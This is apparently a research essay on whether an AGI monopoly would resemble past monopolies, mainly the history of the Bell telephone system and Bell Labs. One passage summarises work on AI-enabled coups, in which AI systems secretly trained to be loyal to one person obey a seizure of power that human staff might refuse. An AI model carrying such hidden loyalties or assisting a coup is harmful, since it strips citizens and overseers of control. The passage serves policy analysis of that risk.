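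Carvalho argues that earlier machines mostly took over physical tasks, which people are not especially good at, so displaced workers could move to jobs that needed more thought. AGI would take those jobs too, and there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder". He also worries that students who see AI outperform most programmers will have less reason to learn programming, which would make the next group of programmers weaker and give employers more reason to automate. The gap between people and machines would then widen even if the machines stopped improving.

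Two standard economic replies deserve weight. The first is that predictions of lasting mass unemployment have failed before. As Kishtainy points out, if two centuries of machinery had steadily destroyed work, few people would still have jobs. He also thinks some tasks, such as cutting hair or soothing a crying toddler, may stay with people. The second reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. That principle guarantees that people could do something worth paying for, but not that the pay would cover rent and food if a machine could do the same thing for pennies.

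Drago and Laine respond to the point about human jobs with the example of teachers. Parents may always want a human teacher, but a government that no longer earns anything from educated workers has less reason to fund schools. Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, predicts that in work "everything will change yet mostly stay the same", with people spending more of their time supervising AI. That is plausible for systems that need supervision, but less so for AGI, which could presumably do much of the supervising itself.

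The argument about schools is part of a larger one about why governments look after people. Drago and Laine think states invest in their citizens because productive citizens pay taxes and unhappy ones can vote a government out or overthrow it. States that live on oil have less need of their citizens' taxes and often invest less in them, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AGI to have the same effect on rich countries, since a state could live on taxes from AI companies. In 2022 the average OECD government got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes. They suggest watching whether that figure rises towards the share that oil states get from oil, which is about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

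Their own evidence shows that the curse isn't automatic. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000, and each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to Oman's welfare state, which they say its rulers built in response to the threat of revolt.

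Drago and Laine reply that AI would make revolts easier to spot and drones would make them easier to defeat. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases reduced it. But this evidence comes from an autocracy, and in democracies people who produce nothing can still vote. Carvalho himself remarks on what would happen to a politician who tried to end Social Security, the American state pension, which retired people receive without working. The comparison is imperfect, because pensioners have working children and paid contributions for decades, but it shows that a government can have strong reasons to support people whose labour it doesn't need.

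Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the votes themselves might stop mattering. People could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without a hostile AI or a single breakthrough, because each step suits someone at the time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a real weakness, because people who lose ground over twenty years have time to object, and past disruptions produced unions, strikes and new political parties. Kulveit and his co-authors would answer that those movements worked because employers needed the strikers' labour.

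Breaking up an AGI monopoly would not solve any of these problems. Carvalho notes that the loss of human skills and the elite's reduced need for citizens do not depend on how many companies sell AI. AI from ten competing suppliers could replace as many workers as AI from one, and probably faster, because prices would be lower.

### Keeping the system for oneself

Exclusive control matters more with AGI because its owner could use it directly instead of selling access to it. A telephone company had no use for millions of telephones except to rent them out, and a vaccine maker can't profit from doses that stay in its warehouse. However high their prices, these firms had to serve the public to make money. The owner of an AGI could have it design drugs or run factories, and then sell the results or keep them.

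The earlier example of a monopolist facing demand of P = 100 − Q shows how this could change the outcome. The company sold 40 units at a price of 60, and buyers gained a consumer surplus of 800. If its capacity is limited, as computing power is, and each unit it keeps is worth 60 to it, it will sell another unit only if the sale adds at least 60 to its revenue. It therefore sells 20 units at a price of 80, and consumer surplus falls to 200. If each unit it keeps is worth 100 or more, the company sells nothing and there is no consumer surplus.

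Carvalho gives an extreme version of this idea. Today, a wealthy family that owns a car factory sells cars and uses the money to buy food and clothes and to pay cooks and gardeners. The government taxes the company's profits, the wages and the purchases. With capable robots, the family could switch the factory to making household robots that grow its food and keep its house, and there would be no sales or wages left to tax.

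This is the most speculative of the mechanisms. Even a household full of robots would want land, energy, minerals and chips that belong to someone else, and a government could tax land or computing power instead of sales. Drago and Laine accept that trade would continue, but expect it to be mostly among people who own such things. Rivals are the more practical obstacle, because a company that keeps its system to itself gains little if customers can get one nearly as good elsewhere. Carvalho thinks such alternatives became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

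Developers already decide who gets their best systems first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. The delay was short and made for safety, unlike the hoarding that Carvalho fears, but a company with no close rival could have extended it for as long as it liked.

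### Force and permanence

Control over access could also become political power. If most firms come to rely on AI for skilled work, its owner could cripple a company or a whole country by cutting off the service. Carvalho compares this to a national labour strike. The owner might instead secretly make a customer's AI worse, which the customer would find hard to prove. Refusing service has a precedent in railroads, which could ruin a shipper by refusing to carry its goods, but no railroad could have withdrawn a large part of a foreign country's skilled labour.

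In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how AI could help someone seize a government by force. Anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems doing those jobs might not refuse. The danger is greatest if someone has secretly trained the systems to be loyal to one person, or if a small group has sole access to the systems best at strategy and cyberattack. Heads of government could plot such a coup as easily as company executives, so nationalising an AGI company would shift this risk to the government rather than remove it.

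Governments still command the armies and control the territory where the companies' data centres are located. Armed forces also adopt new equipment slowly, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how technology spreads. But when they discuss cyberattacks, they grant that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The same must be true of an owner who turns its own system against others, and this is probably the biggest weakness in the argument from slow adoption. Their stronger argument is that rivals can match the best models within months, so defenders would soon have similar tools. But a government that restricts powerful models to keep them from terrorists also protects the leading companies from competition.

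The last mechanism is that an AGI monopoly could be permanent. Patents expire, and the Bell System lost its near-monopoly in 1984. In Aghion and Howitt's model, progress stops if nobody can displace the current winner. An AGI owner with a large enough research lead or enough political power might prevent anyone from displacing it. Drago and Laine add in their series that AGI could freeze today's power structures, because outsiders would no longer be able to rise through talent and hard work.

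People easily overestimate how long a monopoly will last, and open-weight models give outsiders a way to compete that Bell's competitors never had. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many limits on an AI system come from outside it, from laws, physical experiments and the pace of organisations, so a system that redesigned itself would still face them. But a permanent monopoly could matter even if it is unlikely. Governments corrected many of the railroads' abuses after decades of complaint. If there is a one in twenty chance that nobody could correct an AGI owner's abuses, a long list of monopolies that turned out well offers little reassurance, because people could still correct every monopoly on that list.

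### Choosing the comparison

Much of this disagreement is about the reference class, the past events used to estimate what will happen next. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* asks whether AGI belongs with technological revolutions or with the appearance of a smarter species. Carvalho prefers a third comparison, the effect of colonialism on indigenous societies, which lost skills and institutions that had lasted for thousands of years.

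| Comparison | Who draws it | What happened | Where it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, the internet | Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow spread, large gains | Neither could replace most skilled workers |
| Early factories | Acemoglu and Johnson | Hardship for decades, then broad gains | Displaced workers had other work to move into |
| Oil discoveries | Drago and Laine | Prosperity in Norway, misery in Equatorial Guinea | Oil runs out, and oil states still need people to run them |
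| Colonised societies | Carvalho | Collapse of skills and institutions | The colonisers took land and children by force |
| A smarter species | *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* | Other human species died out | An AGI that obeys its owner is not an independent competitor |

None of these cases is close enough to AGI to settle the matter, so it is more useful to ask what produced each outcome and whether AGI would share that feature. If the telephone, power and railroad companies served the public well only where rivals or regulators pushed them, the record supports at most a hope that an AGI monopoly would do the same under similar pressure. Vaccine makers raise the same question because public money supported their research. How much of the gains an AGI owner keeps depends on whether customers and workers can still bargain with it. Withholding the technology, coups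 and permanent control are serious dangers mainly if one firm or a few can keep everyone else from catching up. Whether the old limits on monopolies can be rebuilt depends on whether a government could make such a firm obey an order it didn't like.

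## Telephone service: did the Bell monopoly or its rivals spread the telephone?

Bell was the largest supplier of American telephones while its patents lasted, during the open competition that followed, and later as a regulated near-monopoly, so the telephone allows a cleaner comparison of monopoly and competition than railroads, electricity or vaccines do. Telephones spread fastest, and prices fell most, while Bell had rivals. But competition also split the network, which many customers hated, and the monopoly that followed eventually reached about nine in ten homes.

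### Prices and growth before 1914

Alexander Graham Bell's patents kept other companies out of the telephone business until 1894. *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies* (Gabel and Weiman, 1998) describes Bell managers who saw the telephone as little more than a substitute for the telegraph. Bell charged high prices and sold mainly to businesses and rich households in large cities. Once the patents expired, independent companies entered the market, and by 1907 they had almost half of the country's telephones.

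| Period | Bell's position | Yearly growth in telephones per person | Bell's average local price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade before 1894 | Patent monopoly | 9.7% | Over $70 in 1894 |
| 1894–1907 | Open competition | 23.7% | Falling |
| After 1907 | Buying or absorbing its rivals | 5.1% | $31.30 in 1910, then flat |

At 23.7 per cent a year, the number of telephones per person grows about sixteenfold in thirteen years. At 9.7 per cent, it would have grown a little more than threefold. The growth rate for the monopoly years is uncertain, since Mueller (1994), in *Universal Service in Telephone History*, puts growth around 1895 at only 5 per cent. A lower rate makes competition look better, but a depression had begun in 1893 and would have hurt sales with or without competition.

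The slowdown after 1907 is weaker evidence. Gabel and Weiman warn that the market may have matured. Years of high prices had left many people wanting a telephone, and by 1907 the new companies had reached most of the places without one. Growing exchanges (the offices where operators connected the lines) were also straining their switchboards, which raised costs. Percentages exaggerate the drop as well, because the same number of new telephones is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Mueller's figures for telephones added per hundred people show a much milder slowdown. The country added about 0.28 a year from 1895 to 1902, 0.65 from 1902 to 1912, and 0.49 from 1912 to 1920.

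Bell cut its prices almost everywhere, whether or not it had a competitor. In 1894 its basic yearly rate averaged $68.10 for a business and $56.00 for a home. By 1909 it charged businesses $41.25 and homes $22.80 where it had a competitor, and $36.00 and $23.75 where it had none. A sceptic could conclude that costs were falling everywhere and that the rivals made little difference.

Gabel and Weiman's evidence suggests otherwise. Bell cut prices partly to deter potential rivals, as when it lowered the yearly price of its cheapest New York service from $240 to $150 in 1894. Almost half of the fall in the local Bell companies' costs came from lower equipment rents charged by their parent company. That part of the saving had little to do with better technology, because the parent was giving up some of its monopoly profit.

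### Why the networks refused to connect

A Bell customer usually could not call someone who subscribed to the independent company across the street. Bell refused from the start to connect with the independents, copying Western Union, which had destroyed rival telegraph companies by denying them access to its national network. The courts allowed this because they held that common carriage, the duty to serve all customers, did not require one telephone company to carry another's calls. By 1898 the independents had also stopped asking for connections, and they lobbied against laws that would have required companies to connect. They had signed up many small towns that Bell had passed over, and anyone who wanted to call those towns had to use an independent line.

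Suppose a town has 1,000 telephone users, 600 with Bell and 400 with a rival. A merchant who can afford one telephone will probably choose Bell. If the rival then signs up 300 farmers, it offers 700 people to call and becomes the better choice. If the two networks were connected, the merchant could reach all 1,300 people through either company, and the farmers would give the rival no advantage. Separate networks therefore gave each company a strong reason to sign up even barely profitable or unprofitable customers.

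Both sides offered cheap party lines, which several households shared, and Bell companies sometimes gave service away in cities where an independent had taken many of their subscribers. By 1907 commercial independents had opened about 10,000 exchanges, ten times as many as Bell had opened in its eighteen years of monopoly, and farmers and other rural groups had set up another 17,700 small systems. Bell added some 4,500 exchanges in places with fewer than 10,000 people. A Bell official admitted in 1909 that the company had built many of its lines only to make its service "more valuable than that of our adversary".

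| | 1895 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 252,000 | 13.4 million |
| Telephones per hundred people | 0.36 | 12.7 |
| Share belonging to businesses | 90% | 45% |
| Rural coverage | 3% of telephones, for 62% of the population | 39% of farms had one |

In Iowa, 86 per cent of farms had a telephone by 1920. Nationally, farms were more likely than the average household to have one. Mueller argues that Bell's earlier neglect of the countryside was a choice, because small exchanges were cheap. Operators connected calls by hand, and the work per subscriber increased as an exchange grew.

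The cost fell mainly on businesses that had to rent two telephones so that everyone could reach them. In a typical city with two evenly matched companies, about 12 per cent of users rented both. In one city, almost all large wholesalers had both, but fewer than 15 per cent of neighbourhood shops and homes did. In La Crosse, Wisconsin, people who had only the independent company's telephone waited half an hour on average to be connected when a long-distance call came in on Bell's network.

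Having two telephones was a nuisance, but not ruinously expensive. At the average 1909 rates in competitive markets, a business would have paid $41.25 to Bell and $37.15 to the independent, or $78.40 in all. That is only 15 per cent more than Bell alone had charged in 1894, when there were far fewer people to call. A household that needed only one telephone paid less than half what it would have paid before.

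### Vail's universal service

Theodore Vail became president of AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, for a second time in 1907. He argued for "one system, one policy, universal service" in the company's annual reports, which it sent to thousands of newspapers. He wrote that a telephone with nothing at the other end was "not even a toy or a scientific instrument", and that its value rose with the number of people it could reach. In his view, a network that reached only some subscribers would always be unsatisfactory, because nobody could know in advance which stranger they might urgently need to call.

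Vail also opposed connecting the companies' lines. He argued that a network under many owners would be badly coordinated and technically uneven, and that forced connection would be unfair because a small company would benefit from all the subscribers Bell had paid to sign up. In return for a monopoly, he was willing to let public commissions regulate Bell's rates and service.

Vail used "universal service" to mean that everyone who had a telephone could call everyone else who had one. He made only vague promises about putting one in every home. In a 1975 report to Congress defending its monopoly against new competitors, AT&T redefined the phrase to mean a telephone in every home. Mueller thinks this has misled people ever since into crediting the regulated monopoly with coverage that competition had largely built.

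Mueller argues that the telephone monopoly came from demand, because customers wanted to reach everybody. One owner could give them that, but so could two owners who connected their lines. Mueller rejects the usual explanation, which is that the monopoly came from cost. That explanation appears in Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026), which uses the telephone's history to argue for open access to AI. On this account, duplicate wires and switches made little sense, so each area moved towards one network. But if a switchboard with 10,000 lines costs more to run than two with 5,000 each, switching fails Joskow's cost test for a natural monopoly.

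Mueller makes two claims, and the evidence supports one better than the other. The first, that competition spread the telephone, fits the dates, the prices and the locations of the new exchanges. *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States* (Wallsten, 2007) also gives it some support. It found that states with more concentrated markets had fewer telephones per person, though it used data from only two census years.

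The second claim is that the companies' refusal to connect with each other did more to spread the telephone than competition as such. La Crosse, Wisconsin, provides a small test, because the state ordered the two companies there to connect their long-distance service, which they did in late 1914. The number of subscribers had grown by about 5.5 per cent a year since 1910, and over the next five years it grew by less than 2 per cent. The slowdown fits Mueller's argument, but wartime disruption or a shortage of new customers could also explain it. Wallsten found no sign that states requiring connection had fewer telephones, and in some of his estimates they had more.

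In La Crosse, where Bell was the smaller company, forced connection also did not protect it in the way Vail feared. Bell's share of subscribers had already fallen from 38 per cent in 1910 to 18 per cent in 1914. It kept falling, and Bell agreed to sell out in 1918. In Janesville, where the state ordered connection for local calls as well, neither company suffered.

### From the Kingsbury Commitment to the regulated monopoly

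Bell absorbed many independents by contract instead of buying them. It connected a small company to its long-distance lines if the company stayed within its own territory and refused to deal with Bell's competitors. Gabel and Weiman call the result a cartel. Bell also pushed these partners to raise their rates, because one Bell executive worried that the public would learn from cheap service nearby that low prices could be profitable. Between 1907 and 1914, the Bell System's share of telephones, including its partners' telephones, rose from 63 to 85 per cent.

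In December 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T promised the government that it would stop buying competing companies and would connect independents to its long-distance lines. Mueller found no evidence that any independent ever used this offer of connection, which excluded exchanges within fifty miles of the caller, though people often describe the Kingsbury Commitment, as the promise is known, as the moment the network opened. It mainly kept rival local networks alive for a few years, until Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law in the Willis-Graham Act of 1921.

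By then many people wanted the mergers. City councils and state commissions approved them one by one, and Kentucky held a referendum in 1918 to allow them. Bell's price wars and lobbying were only part of the reason it became a monopoly. Voters and business groups also chose one because they were tired of having two telephones. They rejected the compromise of keeping both companies and requiring them to connect, which Vail and most independents had opposed for years.

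State regulation began at about the same time, with mixed results. In Wallsten's estimates, ten years of oversight by a state commission was associated with about 3 fewer telephones per hundred people, compared with an average of about 6 over the period. Requiring the commission's approval for mergers was associated with about 3 more. Wallsten compared each state with itself over time, but the poorer southern states were often the first to regulate, so other changes in those states may explain part of the lower number of telephones under oversight. The merger estimate suggests that regulators did most good when they slowed Bell's acquisitions.

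The monopoly's later record was good in several ways. About 30 per cent of households had a telephone in 1920, and 92 per cent had one shortly before the 1984 breakup. From 1940 to 1970 the basic monthly rate for a home rose by about 70 per cent while consumer prices nearly tripled, so local service became much cheaper in real terms. Noll (1997), in *A Study of Long-distance Rates*, credits the old Bell System with steady improvements in reliability, clarity and speed of connection. Productivity also rose greatly. A coast-to-coast cable system carried 1,800 conversations in 1946, and the last such system, introduced in 1978, carried 132,000. Automatic switching removed most of the need for operators.

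The monopoly's role in expanding coverage is less clear. Rural coverage fell in the late 1920s and the 1930s, after competition had ended and as the Depression took hold. Mueller attributes most of the later growth to household incomes, which doubled or tripled after the Second World War. Televisions and cars spread widely too, although no single company sold them all.

Bell's defenders often point out that it charged more for long-distance calls to keep local service cheap, a practice called cross-subsidy. Noll dates the policy to the years after the war. Mueller says regulators did not deliberately use it to lower household rates until about 1970, when some 85 per cent of homes already had a telephone. When local rates doubled between 1982 and the early 1990s, hardly anyone gave up their telephone. The subsidy therefore probably connected few homes that would otherwise have gone without,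 although many families must have welcomed the lower bill.

### The Hush-a-Phone and the Carterfone

Bell also banned customers from attaching any device to their telephones that it had not supplied, whether or not the device touched the wires. The ban covered the Hush-a-Phone, a plastic funnel that clipped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. About 40,000 were in use in 1950, alongside more than 35 million Bell telephones. Bell asked customers to remove the funnel and warned that it might cut off their service if they refused (Tran, 2019, *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*).

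In December 1948 the maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service. The FCC held hearings, heard arguments in 1951, and decided in Bell's favour only at the end of 1955. It accepted that the funnel did no physical harm to the network but thought it made speech slightly harder to understand. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1956. Bell had conceded that customers could cup a hand around the mouthpiece, and the judges saw no reason to forbid a device that did the same thing and left the hand free. They ruled that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

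Bell changed its rules as little as it could and kept its ban on outside equipment that connected electrically. It then told customers not to use the Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio. The inventor, Thomas Carter, sued in the 1960s, and the FCC struck down the ban in 1968. Customers gained a general right to attach harmless equipment almost twenty years after the first complaint.

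Bell reasonably worried that faulty devices could damage a shared network, but a safety test would have dealt with that. The long delay also shows how regulation worked in practice. The FCC was supposed to protect customers from the monopoly, but for most of this dispute over a plastic funnel, it protected the monopoly instead.

### State monopolies abroad

In many countries, the government ran the telephone service. France, Germany and Switzerland had state monopolies from the start, while private companies competed in parts of Scandinavia. By 1912 the United States had 8.8 telephones per hundred people and Europe had 0.7. Americans were richer, which explains some of the gap, but the figures had been much closer in 1895, at 0.36 in the United States and 0.25 in Europe.

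In *Ringing in the 20th Century*, Wallsten tried to separate the effect of ownership from that of income, using data on European countries from 1892 to 1914 and on countries around the world in 1913. He found that state monopolies had substantially fewer telephones per person than private monopolies and charged more for long-distance calls. Rural service was also worse under state ownership, although serving unprofitable areas is one of the main arguments for it. Private companies did badly too where their licences let the government take their assets, presumably because they were afraid to invest.

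These are correlations, but there is some reason to think ownership mattered. In *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation* (2005), Wallsten found that governments took control of the telephone mainly where they already ran the telegraph, so the failure of private companies probably wasn't why they stepped in. A government that ran the telegraph also had the problem Arrow described, since each new telephone could reduce its telegraph revenue.

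This comparison favours Bell. Even before regulation, a private monopoly seems to have been better than the typical state monopoly of the time. The comparison is weaker evidence about public provision in general, because a government that wanted to spread the telephone and had no telegraph to protect might have done better.

### How much did the delay of cellular service cost?

The largest estimated loss from the monopoly years comes from the delay of cellular telephone service. Bell Labs developed the technology, which divides a city into small areas, or cells, so that many callers can use the same radio frequencies at once. It was ready by the early 1970s, but American customers could not buy the service until 1983.

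Hausman (1997) estimated what this cost them in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*. He treats a product that isn't on sale as if it were priced at its "virtual price", the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. The gain from introducing the product is the consumer surplus that buyers get when the price falls from the virtual price to the actual price.

To find the virtual price, he needed to know how strongly demand responds to price. He used prices and subscriber numbers from the thirty largest American metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993, and estimated that a price rise of 1 per cent reduced demand by about 0.5 per cent. His more cautious calculation assumes that demand follows a straight line. In 1996 there were 42 million subscribers, who paid an average of about $49 a month. At that rate of response, the price would have to rise by about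 $96 before everyone gave up the service. The average subscriber therefore gained half of that, or $48 a month:

½ × $96 × 12 months × 42 million ≈ $24 billion a year

His main estimate, about $50 billion a year, assumes a curved demand line on which some people would pay far more. The result depends heavily on how much demand responds to price. If a 1 per cent price rise reduced demand by 1 per cent, the cautious figure would fall to about $12 billion. The economist Ariel Pakes, commenting on the paper, was unconvinced by some of the statistics but found the lower estimate believable.

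Hausman then supposed that cellular service had already existed for ten years by 1983. Assuming a price 50 per cent higher than in 1994, he estimated the loss for 1983 alone at $33.5 billion, or $16.7 billion if demand had also been half as large. He estimated that the delay cost close to $100 billion in total.

The total is much less certain than the yearly value. Gregory Rosston, then an economist at the FCC, pointed out that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Hausman spreads the cost of a handset over three years. On that basis, the difference is about $65 a month, which more than doubles the cost of having a cellular telephone and, on the straight-line calculation, would remove about nine-tenths of the gain. Handsets in 1973 would have been worse and even more expensive. An earlier launch might have lowered prices sooner, but $100 billion is probably too high.

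### Who was to blame?

Hausman blames the FCC, which could not decide whether to license AT&T, its competitors or both. Much evidence supports him. According to Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, the FCC turned down AT&T's first proposal in 1947 and took ten years to respond to a formal request made in 1958. Meanwhile, it was holding a large block of frequencies for television. It had planned for about 2,000 stations, but only 603 were broadcasting by 1962, and broadcasters fought to keep the empty channels.

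But much of the FCC's difficulty came from AT&T's monopoly. IEEE's *Calling on the Road* (2025) explains that AT&T saw cellular service as part of its national monopoly and expected to run it alone. Motorola made AT&T's mobile equipment, but according to IEEE-USA InSight, it earned more from selling radio systems to other users, such as taxi dispatchers, and feared that an AT&T cellular network would destroy that business. So Motorola lobbied against the plan. Because every decision about cellular licences affected whether the country's largest monopoly would be extended, AT&T's opponents had a good argument for delay.

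AT&T also had little reason to hurry, because it already earned its money from fixed telephones and doubted that mobile ones would add much. Around the time of the breakup, it predicted about a million cellular subscribers by 1999. The replacement effect was milder here than with the shelved answering machine, since AT&T kept asking for permission, but a newcomer with no fixed lines might have pushed harder.

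But state telephone companies in Japan and the Scandinavian countries introduced cellular service before the United States had it, so monopoly alone can't explain the American delay. The delay arose because nobody trusted the monopolist, AT&T, with a second market, and the FCC could neither approve AT&T's plan nor choose another. The same thing happened with voice mail. AT&T asked to offer it in 1981, but the FCC refused, partly because it feared that AT&T would subsidise it with money from local telephone service, and Bell customers waited until about 1990.

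The delay also brought competition, a benefit that Hausman's total leaves out. In the mid-1970s the FCC planned to license only one cellular operator in each area, which would have been AT&T. By 1981 it had decided to license two. The choice was therefore partly between an early monopoly and a later market with two competitors.

### Prices after 1984

An antitrust settlement broke up the Bell System in 1984. AT&T kept the long-distance business, where it faced competitors such as MCI and Sprint. Separate regional companies took over the local networks, which remained monopolies. The Cato Institute's *What Happens When Local Phone Service Is Deregulated* reports that long-distance prices fell by more than 70 per cent after inflation between 1984 and 2006. The FCC's *Reference Book of Rates, Price Indices, and Household Expenditures for Telephone Service* (2008) puts average long-distance revenue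 at 15 cents a minute in 1992 and 6 cents in 2006.

Local rates, by contrast, rose sharply around the breakup as the old subsidy from long-distance calls shrank. The average monthly charge for a home then rose from $17.70 in 1986 to $24.80 in 2007, but after inflation it fell by about a quarter.

Some of the saving on long-distance calls was only a transfer from customers who made few of them to customers who made many. Long-distance companies paid local companies an access charge for each call, and regulators cut these charges while adding a fixed monthly fee to every customer's bill. Noll cites a study by William and Lester Taylor which found that the cuts in access charges were more than enough to account for the fall in interstate prices in the first years after the breakup.

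Noll goes further and doubts that competition lowered prices at all. He plotted the price of a call from New York to Los Angeles from 1915 to 1993 and found that it fell at a nearly constant rate, with no lasting change in 1984. He credits better technology for the decline. AT&T's yearly spending on sales and advertising rose from $776 million in 1984 to $2.1 billion in 1992, an increase equal to more than half of what it saved on access charges.

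His chart is a good reason not to credit the breakup with a trend that was already seventy years old. But it covers only AT&T's prices on one route, and a steady decline doesn't prove that prices fell for the same reason throughout. Without the breakup, regulators might have kept prices falling after 1984, or AT&T might have kept more of the savings for itself. The series also stops in 1993, before most of the fall to 6 cents a minute.

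## Bell Labs: did monopoly profits pay for invention?

Noll credits better technology for the long fall in the price of a telephone call, and much of that technology came from Bell Labs, the Bell System's research laboratory. The laboratory also invented the transistor, the switch on which modern computers depend. People who credit monopoly with progress often cite Bell Labs, since it is hard to imagine a company facing constant competition paying for so much open-ended research. Two antitrust settlements allow a partial test of this view. The 1956 settlement took away Bell's control of its patents, the 1984 settlement broke up the company, and economists have counted the patents that followed.

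### A research budget from telephone bills

AT&T owned the local operating companies and Western Electric, which made their equipment. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs, which opened in 1925. The operating companies paid AT&T a share of their revenue for research and other central services, and Western Electric paid for development work out of its equipment sales. Since the operating companies bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, most of this money came from telephone bills.

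Regulators set those bills so a company could cover its costs and earn a fair return on its capital. Suppose an operating company has costs of 90 and regulators allow it a return of 10, so customers pay 100. If it spends another 3 on research and regulators accept the expense, customers pay 103, and shareholders still get their 10 whether or not the research succeeds. Bell could take on long, uncertain projects because its customers paid for the failures too.

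Bell Labs had a steady income and little prospect of a windfall, so its funding differed somewhat from the lure of very large profits that Schumpeter had in mind. It worked more like a small tax on telephone service. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that research took 2 to 3 per cent of the Bell System's turnover between 1966 and 1982. As Bell's operating revenue rose from $3.2 billion in 1950 to $11 billion in 1965, the laboratory's staff grew from 6,000 to 15,000.

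A government could have levied a similar tax and run a laboratory itself. The American government already gave Bell Labs a great deal of work, including about a thousand military projects during the Second World War.

### What the laboratory made, and what it kept back

The best argument for letting a monopolist pay for basic research is that it can use almost any discovery and keep most of the benefit. When Bell Labs opened, nobody knew which sciences would matter for telephones, so its first head of research, Harold Arnold, wanted to cover everything from metallurgy and magnetism to physiology and psychology. Such broad research made sense for the company because it was so large that almost any discovery would probably help some part of it. A small telephone company that paid for a discovery about electrons would get only a small part of the benefit, and its competitors would get the rest.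 In the 1950s Bell controlled 98 per cent of American long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of local ones, so it could expect to keep most of what a discovery was worth to telephone service.

Bell Labs produced several major inventions. Telephone equipment used vacuum tubes to amplify signals, which were bulky and often burned out. In 1947 John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley made the first working transistor, which could do the same job in a small piece of solid material. A year later Claude Shannon published information theory, which gives the maximum rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably. The solar cell followed in 1954 and the Unix operating system in 1969.

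Patent counts understate how unusual Bell Labs was. Its staff in 1950 included four future winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, though its patents per researcher were about average. The laboratory employed about 2,000 scientists and engineers that year, roughly 1 per cent of the American total, and Bell obtained roughly 1 per cent of American patents.

The company also kept inventions from the public, including the answering machine and the magnetic tape that Hickman developed in the 1930s. An FCC investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but was using only 4,225 of the inventions they covered. Many of the rest were probably by-products of wide-ranging research, but a company can also hold a patent to block competitors. The government later accused Bell of withholding its basic vacuum-tube patents from telegraph companies, which needed them to compete with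 the telephone.

### The 1956 consent decree

In January 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric. It argued that Bell had closed the market for telephone equipment because its operating companies had exclusive contracts with Western Electric and Bell refused to license patents to competitors. The government wanted to split Western Electric into three competing firms and make AT&T buy its equipment through competitive bidding. It also wanted Bell to license all its patents at reasonable royalties.

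Bell Labs had helped invent the Allies' radar, and it now ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1952, the Department of Defense helped Bell get the case frozen because of the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, Bell pressed for a dismissal. Attorney General Herbert Brownell instead asked Bell to suggest concessions it could make "with no real injury".

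AT&T sent its list in 1954, and the only major concession on it was to license patents. The Secretary of Defense supported the company, writing to Brownell that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". At the end of 1955 the Justice Department agreed to a settlement along the lines AT&T had proposed.

The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides agreed to. It took effect in January 1956 and left the Bell System in one piece. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge, which was 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. The free licences excluded General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, because they already had agreements to share patents with Bell. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents but had to license them to anyone who applied. The decree also barred Bell from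 every business outside telecommunications.

Investors seem to have thought the settlement was lenient on Bell. In early 1954, as it took shape, AT&T's shares gained about 11 per cent relative to other large companies, and the decree did not reverse the gain. A House subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit", because Western Electric still supplied the operating companies without competition.

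### Did the free patents lead to new inventions?

Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, even patents that anyone may use for free. Watzinger and colleagues therefore counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents with other owners. Each comparison patent came out in the same year as a Bell patent, was in the same technology class, and had received the same number of citations in the five years before 1949. The method assumes that without the decree, the two groups would have kept receiving citations at the same rate.

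The two groups did keep pace from 1949 to 1954. From 1955 to 1960, the average Bell patent received 0.135 citations a year from other companies, when the comparison patents suggest it would otherwise have received 0.115. The increase was therefore

0.020 / 0.115 ≈ 17 per cent

The increase began a year before the decree, which is a slight problem for attributing it to the decree. But AT&T had offered to license its patents in 1954, and by early 1955 Bell was delaying its pending patents so that they would come out too late for free licensing. Companies that followed the negotiations could have known that free licensing was coming.

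General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already shared patents with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new. They had made 12 per cent of all citations to Bell patents, and they did not start citing Bell more after the decree. If Bell's technologies had simply become more promising in 1955, these companies should have cited them more too.

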